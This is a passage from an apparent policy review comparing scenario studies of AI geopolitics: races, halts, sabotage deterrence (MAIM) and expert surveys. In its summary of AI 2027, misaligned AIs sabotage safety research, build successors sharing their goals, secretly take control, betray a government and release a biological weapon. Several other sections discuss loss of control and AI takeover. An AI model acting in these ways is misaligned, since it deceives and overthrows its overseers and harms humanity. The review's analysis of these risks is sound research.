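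"The AGI Coup", "Rogue ASI" and "Loss of Control" all end with AIs in charge. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use one scenario for both a single rogue superintelligence and several, because they doubt that fighting among the AIs would return control to people. By contrast, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for having many AIs depends on the hope that some of them would be friendly enough to protect humanity.

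### How dangerous is each path?

MIRI's four scenarios are courses of action, and Barnett and Scher rate each for its risk of four kinds of disaster. "Off Switch and Halt" means building the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then stopping it, perhaps for decades. In "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and then controls AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves development to private companies, much as now. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

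| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the pair's own judgements and apply to each scenario as described. The good ratings for a halt assume that governments manage to build and enforce one, and the table in their paper lists the difficulty of doing so as a separate drawback. Suppose an enforced halt carries a 5 percent risk of losing control and the present course carries 60 percent. If an attempt at a halt succeeds one time in three and otherwise leaves the world on its present course, the risk for a government that makes the attempt is

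1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 60% ≈ 42%

That would still be a good reason to try, but 42 percent is far from low. A failed attempt could also make matters worse, for instance if one country stopped while another continued in secret.

Barnett and Scher don't expect most of these arrangements to last. They call Light-Touch untenable because governments will want more control once AI matters to national security, and they call the stability of mutual sabotage ambiguous. Even the halt is "not a complete strategy" because someone eventually has to decide how to resume development. All four are therefore transitional, though the halt is meant to last a long time.

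### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 experts from around the world in fields such as security, law and governance. They predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be.

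On concentration, 46 percent of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, and an average would be misleading because it would fall in that range. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that respondents may disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better, or may mean different things by diffusion. The second explanation is quite plausible, since whether China's best developers count as frontier actors depends on how far behind the leaders a frontier actor can be.

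Respondents agreed much more about governance. The mean score was 32 and the median 29, and over 80 percent gave a score below 50. Combined with the answers to the first question, this means that at least 34 percent (54 + 80 − 100) expected both wide diffusion and weak governance, which is roughly "The Wild Frontier". At least 26 percent (46 + 80 − 100) expected a few leading actors and weak governance, as in "Cold War 2".

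The survey also asked which events would change these predictions. More than 60 percent thought capability would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading AI company, or if an accident threatened national security or public safety. More than 65 percent thought it would spread if there were a major open release, or if a coalition of countries in the Global South pooled their compute. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate capability, and 43 percent thought a binding treaty would, perhaps because they had nuclear agreements in mind. If there were large protests, 22 percent expected more concentration, 25 percent expected more diffusion, and just over half expected little effect.

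More than 70 percent of respondents expected a binding treaty or a serious accident to make governance more coherent. The treaty result is nearly true by definition, since a binding treaty is a form of coherent governance. The accident result is more informative, and it supports the assumption behind "The Corked Bottle" that an accident could produce a treaty. Forty-four percent expected protests to help, while 35 percent expected them to make little difference. These answers cover the direction of each effect but not how likely the events are.

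The survey's scales are also little help in judging stability. Two or three frontier actors in 2035 could be in a secure standoff or in a race about to end, and the scales would not distinguish the two. They also don't show which actor is strongest, whether rivals could resist it, or whether people would still control the AI. The survey does show that few experts expect strong common rules within a decade, although the experts expressed little confidence in their predictions.

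### Why the middle is wide in some studies and narrow in others

Many of the scenarios in these studies are intermediate. The counts in the table are approximate because most of the scenarios end before it is clear whether the situation would last.

| Study | Method | What separates its worlds | Intermediate worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Existing research and 26 interviews | One developer or several; who gains | About six of eight |
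| CFG | Nine yes-or-no questions; 20 outside experts | Speed of progress; centralised or decentralised development | At least five of ten endings |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 30 combinations; workshop of about 30 people | Capability, human control and number of actors | Three of five, but only one of the three with superintelligence |
| Barnett and Scher | Analysis of existing strategies | How governments respond to AI | All four at first, with only a halt meant to last |
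| Council on Foreign Relations | Survey of more than 350 experts | Concentration of capability; coherence of governance | No scenarios counted; two predictions for 2035 |

The studies differ most in how fast AI is expected to pass from human level to superintelligence. If this transition takes six months and begins at a random moment in the five years before the date a study examines, there is only a 10 percent chance that it will be under way on that date. It is therefore reasonable to leave the transition out of a snapshot of 2030, as the Canadian exercise did. But six months is long enough for a war, a coup or an emergency treaty, any of which could determine what follows. CNAS gives this period more attention by dividing the competition into four phases: the United States and China both pursue advanced AI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. Sole possession is then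 a phase that a rival might end, although the phases could blur if nobody can tell exactly when advanced AI has arrived.

The studies also disagree about whether a lead compounds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that anyone with a controllable superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone without one. This leaves little room for a world where one country has superintelligence and another has weaker AI and a large nuclear arsenal. But the first risk their workshop participants named in the single-superintelligence scenario was a nuclear confrontation, possibly started by an adversary before the gap became too wide, which gives some reason to doubt such a neat division. Pavel and colleagues are less certain that being first matters so much, and say that a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

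Whether governments believe that a lead in AI grows over time may matter even before anyone knows if it does. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to advanced AI. Those who thought the first to develop it would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. A mistaken belief that a lead will grow could therefore cut short a balance of power that would otherwise have lasted.

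If alignment is hard, the number of competitors matters much less. Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence built in the near future to be misaligned by default, so they think it would make little difference whether America or China built it first. They also doubt that defence can keep up with attack, especially against biological weapons, which makes them pessimistic about a stable multipolar world even if people stay in control. On these assumptions, an intermediate scenario can last only without superintelligence. Most of the RAND scenarios instead assume that developers can keep AI under control, or at least that failures will fall short of a takeover, which makes lasting rivalries much more plausible.

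The studies also differ in how easy they make it to imagine an agreement. CFG asks whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous models. A deal between only the United States and China would count as no agreement. In the Canadian exercise, agreements are mainly recommendations for dealing with each scenario, and a plateau imposed by treaty appears only as a variation on "Precarious Precipice". Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that such a plateau would be hard to maintain but could be prosperous and much less precarious than one that arose by accident. The treaty-based plateau might be the most attractive intermediate world in any of the four studies.

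Formal models have the same problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to advanced AI as a series of games. It eventually adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to more actors, which could create the conditions for cooperation. A model that leaves out shared dangers removes one of rivals' main reasons to make a deal, so the absence of a deal in that model is weak evidence about what real governments would do.

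### Why counting scenarios is not forecasting

Most of the worlds in the table are intermediate, but that isn't evidence that an intermediate future is likely, because authors can split or merge scenarios without learning anything new. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest six variants of "Hyperpower", with the superintelligence under an American or Chinese government or company, some other actor, or an international organisation. Counting each variant as a separate scenario would have raised the share of unipolar worlds from one in five to six in ten without changing the chance of a unipolar outcome.

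The same study has three scenarios with superintelligence, and in two of them people control it. According to the study, such control is nevertheless highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon. The two scenarios are included because some companies and governments are hoping for them, so two out of three is not an estimate of the probability that people would keep control.

Exploratory scenarios describe what would happen if certain assumptions held. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, and Pavel and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions. A forecast has to give a probability or at least name the most likely course, so that later events can count against it. The 17, 25 and 58 percent estimate in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is a forecast, even if its inputs are rough.

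Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If someone is 80 percent sure of the answer to each of CFG's nine questions, and the answers are independent, their chance of getting all nine right is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. A story that adds particular companies, dates and accidents is even less likely.

Agreement among the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. The experts who commented on CFG's drafts included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as well as two members of the team behind *AI 2027* and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whose support the RAND study acknowledges. Sharing ideas probably improved the scenarios, but a blind spot in this fairly small group could appear in all of them.

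Forecasting how long the world might remain in intermediate scenarios would require estimates of how likely each scenario is to lead to each of the others, and how long each is likely to last. Barnett and Scher come closest, with a diagram of how one scenario could lead to another, but they include no probabilities and assume, for the diagram, that humanity avoids catastrophe at every step.

Scenarios are more useful for testing policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, such as stronger cyber defences and reporting of AI incidents, from "necessary bets" that are mainly useful in one scenario, such as the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They want governments to start on both now, because some of the bets would take too long to prepare in an emergency. For a no-regrets measure, it hardly matters which scenario is most likely. But a bet that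 costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion in a single scenario is worth the money only if that scenario has more than a 5 percent chance, and none of the four studies gives numerical probabilities for its scenarios.

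## What happens if rivals race without an agreement?

In 2026 the leading AI powers were already racing without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical resources limit them, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. The AI company Conjecture and the AI Futures Project, which have made two of the most detailed attempts to project how such a race would end, see almost no chance of a lasting balance.

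### Conjecture's three endings

Conjecture's paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), assumes that countries fail to create any arrangement able to prevent dangerous AI development. The superpowers then race to build AI that would overpower everyone else. If such AI is possible, the race can end in only three ways: one superpower wins a decisive strategic advantage, humans permanently lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's research programme and starts a major war.

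The argument depends mainly on the claim that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. If the countries behind can predict or observe this progress, they eventually realise that they will lose everything unless they act, and they attack. If nobody attacks, the leader's AI becomes strong enough to defeat every rival, and the outcome depends on whether people still control it.

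Countries outside the race can do little except back a superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a ruinous war. If each of these had an independent two-in-three chance, the wager would succeed about 30 percent of the time. Even if it did, the smaller country would have no protection against a superpower that decided to ignore its sovereignty.

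A lasting balance is missing from the model because several assumptions exclude it.

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| AI capability outweighs every other source of power | A weaker AI power stays independent, for instance because it has nuclear weapons |
| The leader's advantage keeps growing once AI automates research | Followers stay close or catch up |
| Progress continues until a decisive advantage is possible | The race stalls |
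| A country with a decisive advantage uses it | The leader holds back and rivals survive |
| No effective agreement emerges | The rivals limit the race together |

The growing advantage is the most important of these, and automating research doesn't guarantee it. Let *A* be a country's AI capability, and suppose that

growth in *A* per month = *A*^φ

where φ measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Consider a follower three months behind on the same path. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two countries never changes. If φ is 2, growth is explosive, and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. A year before that date the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower, and a month before it, four times. If φ is 1/2, because discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, the leader is 1.8 times as capable after a year but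 only 1.2 times after three.

AI does the research in all three cases, but the ratio grows only in the explosive one, and even explosive growth has to stop eventually. *AI 2027* gives an example of how soon that might happen. If ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, AI that made research a hundred times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A follower three months behind would then catch up in about three months, and the model's conclusion would depend on whether that gave the leader enough time to disarm its rival.

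A country that loses the AI race might still be too dangerous to invade. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the other side noticed and acted. A country can, for instance, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. James Fearon makes a similar case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He points out that nobody could properly test a disarming strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random.

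### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells the story of a race month by month. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says he and his co-writers wanted a concrete story that other people could disagree with. The leading American company, "OpenBrain", uses AI to speed up its own research. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and is about six months behind, so in early 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The theft makes the race closer and harder to slow. Within about a year, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence.

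OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the AI is misaligned and may be sabotaging safety research. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

If the committee votes to continue, the AIs design successors that share their own goals, and by 2028 they are directing a rapid build-up of robots and factories. That year the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint system, on chips that can run nothing else. Both countries' AIs are misaligned, so the joint system serves their goals rather than either government's. For two years, an outside observer would see two sovereign powers keeping a peace agreement, although people have already lost control. In 2030 the joint system kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

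In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and adopts a safer design, which happens to work. The two countries again make a deal through their AIs, but this time only China's are misaligned. China's AIs betray the Chinese government and help install one friendly to the United States. The race leads to a unipolar outcome, with a small group in charge of the winning AI.

Lifland and his co-authors considered the first ending more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Their failure is some evidence that a long, safe pause is hard to reach from the middle of a race, though it may partly reflect the limits of what a few people could imagine. The team later wrote a much longer story in which the superpowers do agree to slow down.

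Detailed forecasts like this tend to leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely course would never include such an event, yet over five years there is an 84 percent chance of at least one. He thinks *AI 2027* probably includes too few of them. Surprises such as a sudden coup, an indecisive war or a failed technology could each keep the world on an intermediate trajectory.

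### Plans B, C and D

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a verified slowdown but also sketches what might happen without one. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three such scenarios. Under Plan D, for "default", American companies race each other and China as fast as they can. Plan C allows some regulation, but delays AI development by no more than a few months so that the United States stays ahead. Plan B adds attacks on China's AI programme to gain more time.

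Talks with China fail in all three stories because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Plan B ends with an American president under pressure to hand power to the AIs or escalate towards war. Plans C and D conclude by referring readers back to the slowdown and race endings of *AI 2027*, so they don't independently confirm that earlier story.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the numbers from a supplement in which Lifland compares the plans. "C+" is a version of Plan C with government regulation rather than voluntary delay by the leading company. The middle columns are Lifland's own rough estimates for a plan that begins in early 2029, and the last column shows the range across five of the authors.

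| Plan | From automated programming to AI able to take over | Avoids an AI takeover | Great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The five authors' estimates for Plan D average about 33 percent. Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean both put it at 30, while Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts it at 50. Any one author's total for Plans B, C+ and C must lie between 26 and 60 percent. A common shorthand of 40 percent for Plans B and C together and 30 percent for Plan D would fit these ranges, though its figure for Plan D is below both Larsen's estimate and the average.

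Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt disagree even more about what a race would lead to. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 10 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at 55 percent. A government that relied on Greenblatt's estimate would have much more reason to ask what the world would look like after a race.

Lifland estimates both the chance of avoiding AI takeover and the chance of a great future. Subtracting the second from the first gives a rough probability that people stay in control but things still go badly or fall well short of great. This is 25 percent for Plan B, 20 percent for both versions of Plan C and 15 percent for Plan D. A hostile standoff would mostly belong in this category, along with dictatorships and the aftermath of major wars. A lasting rivalry is therefore possible even under these pessimistic estimates, but we can't tell from them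 how much of the 15 to 25 percent it would make up.

### Later dates, but the same speed

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. His median for an "automated coder", the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, later slipped to late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. By July 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2028. *AI 2040* assumes that, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030.

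According to Hamamoto, the group found in August that AI was advancing 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

These revisions changed when the explosion starts but barely changed its length. Both *AI 2027* and Plan D allow roughly a year between automated programming and superintelligence. *AI 2027* says that progress in its decisive year could plausibly be five times slower or faster, so the same progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Rivals would have little time to react in ten weeks, but in five years they could expand their own programmes, negotiate, or attack.

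### Why a country that is falling behind might attack

Fearon's commitment problem is that rivals can't bind themselves to keep a promise. When power is shifting, this can lead to preventive war, because a country that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

Suppose two countries are dividing ten periods of benefits, each worth 1, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now and a 30 percent chance from the second period onwards. A war costs it *c*. If it fights now, it can expect

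0.5 × 10 − *c* = 5 − *c*

If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole of that period's benefits, worth 1. After that, the rival only has to match what the declining country could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 9 − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 2.7 − *c* = 3.7 − *c*

The declining country does better by fighting, and making war more expensive doesn't seem to change this, since *c* appears on both sides. Its rival would promise it a larger share of the later periods to prevent the attack, but would have no reason to keep that promise once the danger had passed.

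The cost of war cancels out only because the stronger country keeps everything that peace saves. If war would cost each country the same amount and they split the savings equally, the declining country gets 2.7 from the later periods, so waiting is worth 3.7 in total. War is then better than waiting only if it costs less than 1.3. However hard the stronger country bargains, the declining country can't get less than nothing from the later periods, so waiting is always worth at least the 1 it gets in the first period. A war costing more than 4 is therefore never worth it. Nuclear war would surely cost more than that, unless leaders thought submission would be worse than destruction.

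If war would bring greater losses later than now, waiting can look worse to the declining country. With losses of 1 today and 2 afterwards, fighting now is worth 4 to that country and waiting is worth at most 1.7 under the hard bargain, because its threat to fight later is much weaker. The greater losses encourage peace only if the declining country gets a share of what is saved by avoiding war.

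Slower shifts in power also remove the motive to fight. If the chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 percent after the first period, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.45 × 9 − *c*, or 5.05 − *c*, slightly more than fighting. If the chance keeps falling by five points at each step until it reaches 30 percent, the total decline is the same as before, but the rival can offer enough at every step to make waiting worthwhile. An intelligence explosion is dangerous in this model because it could cause the whole decline in one step.

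A credible promise would solve the problem. If war means a loss of 1, the declining country expects 4 from fighting now, so it would accept all of the first period and a third of each later one, worth 1 + 3. Its rival would get 6, compared with 4 from a war. But from the second period on, the rival could offer only 1.7 in total instead of 3 without provoking a war. Outside inspection could reveal this cheating, but the declining country would also need a way to punish it to make it unprofitable.

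Leaders act on their beliefs about these numbers. In another paper from the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She builds on Robert Jervis's "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive preparations frighten another because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through the period before AGI quickly and openly could be safer than prolonging it.

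Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals whose simulations gave similar results would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes separate systems run by governments and companies, with some common testing standards, rather than a single world system.

Her argument requires each side to know roughly how the other is doing, through published test results or the size of its computing facilities. She accepts that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that is open while its rival hides may lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Kokotajlo's current estimate is more accurate, the ambiguous period will already be short, and shortening it further would bring much less benefit.

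In Conjecture's model, by contrast, openness makes war more likely because a visible lead provokes an attack. The numbers from the previous example show how both views could be right. Suppose a government has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today and doesn't know whether its rival is about to surge ahead, which would cut that chance to 30 percent. If it puts the chance of a surge at 50 percent, its expected chance of winning next period is 40 percent. Waiting is then worth at most 4.6 − *c*, so it attacks. With full information it would attack only when a surge was coming, so openness halves the risk of war. But if it puts the chance of a surge at only 20 percent, waiting is worth up to 5.14 − *c*, and an uninformed government stays at peace. Openness would then raise the risk of war from zero to 20 percent.

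In this example, openness helps governments that are already frightened, meaning they put the chance of a surge above 28 percent, and endangers calmer ones that put it lower. Speed is harder to defend than openness because a faster race makes shifts in power more abrupt, and abrupt shifts produce preventive wars.

Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, worries more about accidents. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. Better procedures may explain some of the change, but he doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

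### When the danger is shared

Game theory gives a more hopeful reason for restraint, since cooperation produces the most economic growth in Root's first model, a game played once between the United States and China. Yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of striking first makes the competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. That threat loses its force if one breakthrough might end the game.

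A simple example shows why the shared dangers in Root's last version could change the result. Suppose a country gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if it alone sabotages, 1 if both sabotage and 0 if only its rival does. Sabotage is then better whatever the rival does. Now let each country that sabotages add ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by *L*. Sabotaging a cooperative rival yields 5 − 0.1*L*, which is worse than cooperating if *L* is above 20. If the rival sabotages, sabotaging too yields 1 − 0.2*L* and cooperating yields −0.1*L*, so cooperating is better if *L* is above 10.

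A large enough shared danger makes cooperation the best choice for both countries, even without a treaty. But if *L* is between 10 and 20, each country wants to sabotage when the other holds back and to hold back when the other sabotages. Each then has a reason to appear reckless so that the other gives way. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will behave as if *L* were zero. Persuading a rival that misaligned AI is a real threat could therefore help keep the peace as much as a change in the balance of forces would.

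### Races that don't end cleanly

A war might not settle the contest, because the two sides could destroy each other's datacentres without either being able to occupy the other. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a war destroyed 90 percent of it and growth then resumed at the same rate, capacity would recover in about 23 months. Losing the factories that make advanced chips could delay recovery by many years, but researchers would still know how to build the AI. A long pause would follow only if the survivors destroyed the chip industry too, or were frightened enough to agree not to start again.

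A country could also win the race and choose not to dominate the others. After defeating Japan in 1945, the United States occupied and disarmed it, then restored its sovereignty. The leading country's restraint would have to survive changes of government. If each new president had an 80 percent chance of continuing it, there would be a 33 percent chance that five in a row would do so. A rival two years behind might need restraint from only one president before it caught up. If the lead kept growing, as in Conjecture's model, the rival would depend permanently on the leader's goodwill, and the result would be unipolar even if the leader never used force.

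The race could also stall before AI can automate its own research. Conjecture's paper covers this case only briefly, because no single factor would then decide the outcome. It still describes serious dangers, including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, mass manipulation by persuasive AI, and automation that leaves a few people with most of the power. Kokotajlo considers a stall unlikely, citing a long record of failed predictions that progress was about to stop. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a new task, but AI companies can generate enormous amounts of data about their own research.

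A stall would remove much of the motive for preventive war, since a country that expects to be just as strong next year loses little by waiting. But its government would have to believe the stall was real. If visible progress stopped while both sides kept their best systems secret, each might suspect the other of having found a way forward.

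## Could threats of sabotage keep rivals level?

A government that suspects its rival of a secret breakthrough can try to disable the rival's AI project, an option between waiting and going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this to stop one another from gaining an overwhelming lead, and that the expectation of sabotage could discourage anyone from seeking one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

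### How the threat would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics and explains which projects should face threats of sabotage. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves. A country that started one might leap far ahead of rivals that had been only months behind, or it might lose control of the result. AI that only helps human researchers would not provoke an attack, nor would ordinary commercial services.

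The responses escalate from covert sabotage that slows a project down to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on datacentres, and finally wider hostilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, points out that escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

The threat needs four conditions:

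- Each power can see roughly what the other is building.
- Each can disrupt the other's project before it succeeds.
- Both know what would provoke an attack.
- Each would rather sabotage its rival than be dominated, and would rather give up its own project than fight an open war over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can already disrupt each other's projects. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that developers can't easily bury them. Most companies' security is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

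The preferences in the last condition are less certain. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If sabotage is sure to work unless it starts a war, the government will attack if it puts the risk of war below 10 percent. If sabotage has only an even chance of working, the limit falls to about 5 percent. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests that China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

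### Catching a bid in time

Detection depends heavily on how long a bid for dominance takes. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret bid each month, the chance of discovering it within *n* months is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The rival discovers a twelve-month bid 72 percent of the time, but a three-month bid only 27 percent of the time. To catch the shorter bid as often, it would need about a 34 percent chance of detecting it each month. Faster AI progress therefore weakens the threat of sabotage even if spying gets no harder.

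The difference is larger if the rival needs time to respond. If an attack takes two months to prepare, the rival has a 65 percent chance of discovering a twelve-month bid in time, within its first ten months, but only a 10 percent chance of discovering a three-month bid in time, within its first month.

Whether these odds would deter anyone depends on the loss from a failed bid. Suppose success is worth 100, holding back is worth nothing, and a bid always fails if the rival discovers it. With a 72 percent chance of discovery, a bid is unattractive only if the loss from failure is more than about 39. With a 27 percent chance, the loss has to be more than about 269, well over twice the value of success.

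Losing the project alone may be a much smaller loss than that. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that a country which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. The threat of sabotage then adds little beyond wasted money and effort. If that waste counts as a loss of 10, the threat deters a bid only when the chance of stopping it is above 91 percent. If the chance is lower, the attacker must threaten more than the project.

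Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, leaving less for research, and might choose slower methods that look less threatening. This is a good argument that the threat of sabotage could delay such a country, but it implies that some bids would go ahead.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

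Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks most of them, or may lack them.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress towards superintelligence may be gradual |
| Visibility | Defenders can see missiles coming | Projects may be secret, and their power hard to judge |
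| Attribution | The attacker's identity is clear | Cyberattacks can imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what a victim could still do |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads don't launch themselves | Advanced AI may escape human control |
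| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the other would respond | Governments have no settled expectations |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this criticism applies the wrong standard to MAIM. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and a country may fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible.

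Hendrycks and Khoja are right about this, but they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no obvious reason doesn't give that warning, because the rival may blame a software fault and try again. To warn the rival, the saboteur has to give up some of the secrecy that made the attack safe.

Nuclear deterrence also protects the datacentres that MAIM would put at risk. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. Leaders who expect nuclear retaliation will be less willing to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's datacentres.

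Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

### What would count as a bid for dominance?

A rival could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need human help fell from 88 percent to 60, then 30, then 5, no single drop would be an obvious point for China to attack.

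MIRI adds that general progress is hard to separate from dangerous progress. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. Its abilities can also grow after training as people find better ways to use it, so even the developers may not know how close they are to the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threshold can be useful without being precise. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat. Courts likewise enforce laws that use imprecise words like "reasonable". Governments could begin with a rough threshold and clarify it through regular talks.

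The infrastructure example is less reassuring than it looks, because an ambiguous threshold is easier to tolerate when staying well below it requires little sacrifice. An attacker can do so by leaving the power grid alone, but a company trying to stay well below a threshold for automated research has to give up some of the tools that make it competitive, and its rivals may not believe that it has.

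Another problem with drawing the line at full automation, MIRI's essay warns, is that the transition from there to superintelligence could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the transition taking months to years, which is long enough to act. But the three-month bid, at the low end of that range, escapes detection nearly three times out of four. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the line might have to move earlier, and MIRI's essay proposes drawing it around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors can count these more easily, but limiting them would also delay harmless uses of AI.

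### Hidden projects and false alarms

Intelligence agencies can see a rival's chips and datacentres but may miss advances in its algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. Agencies would have to watch for such advances across many companies and sites, some of which might be spreading false information.

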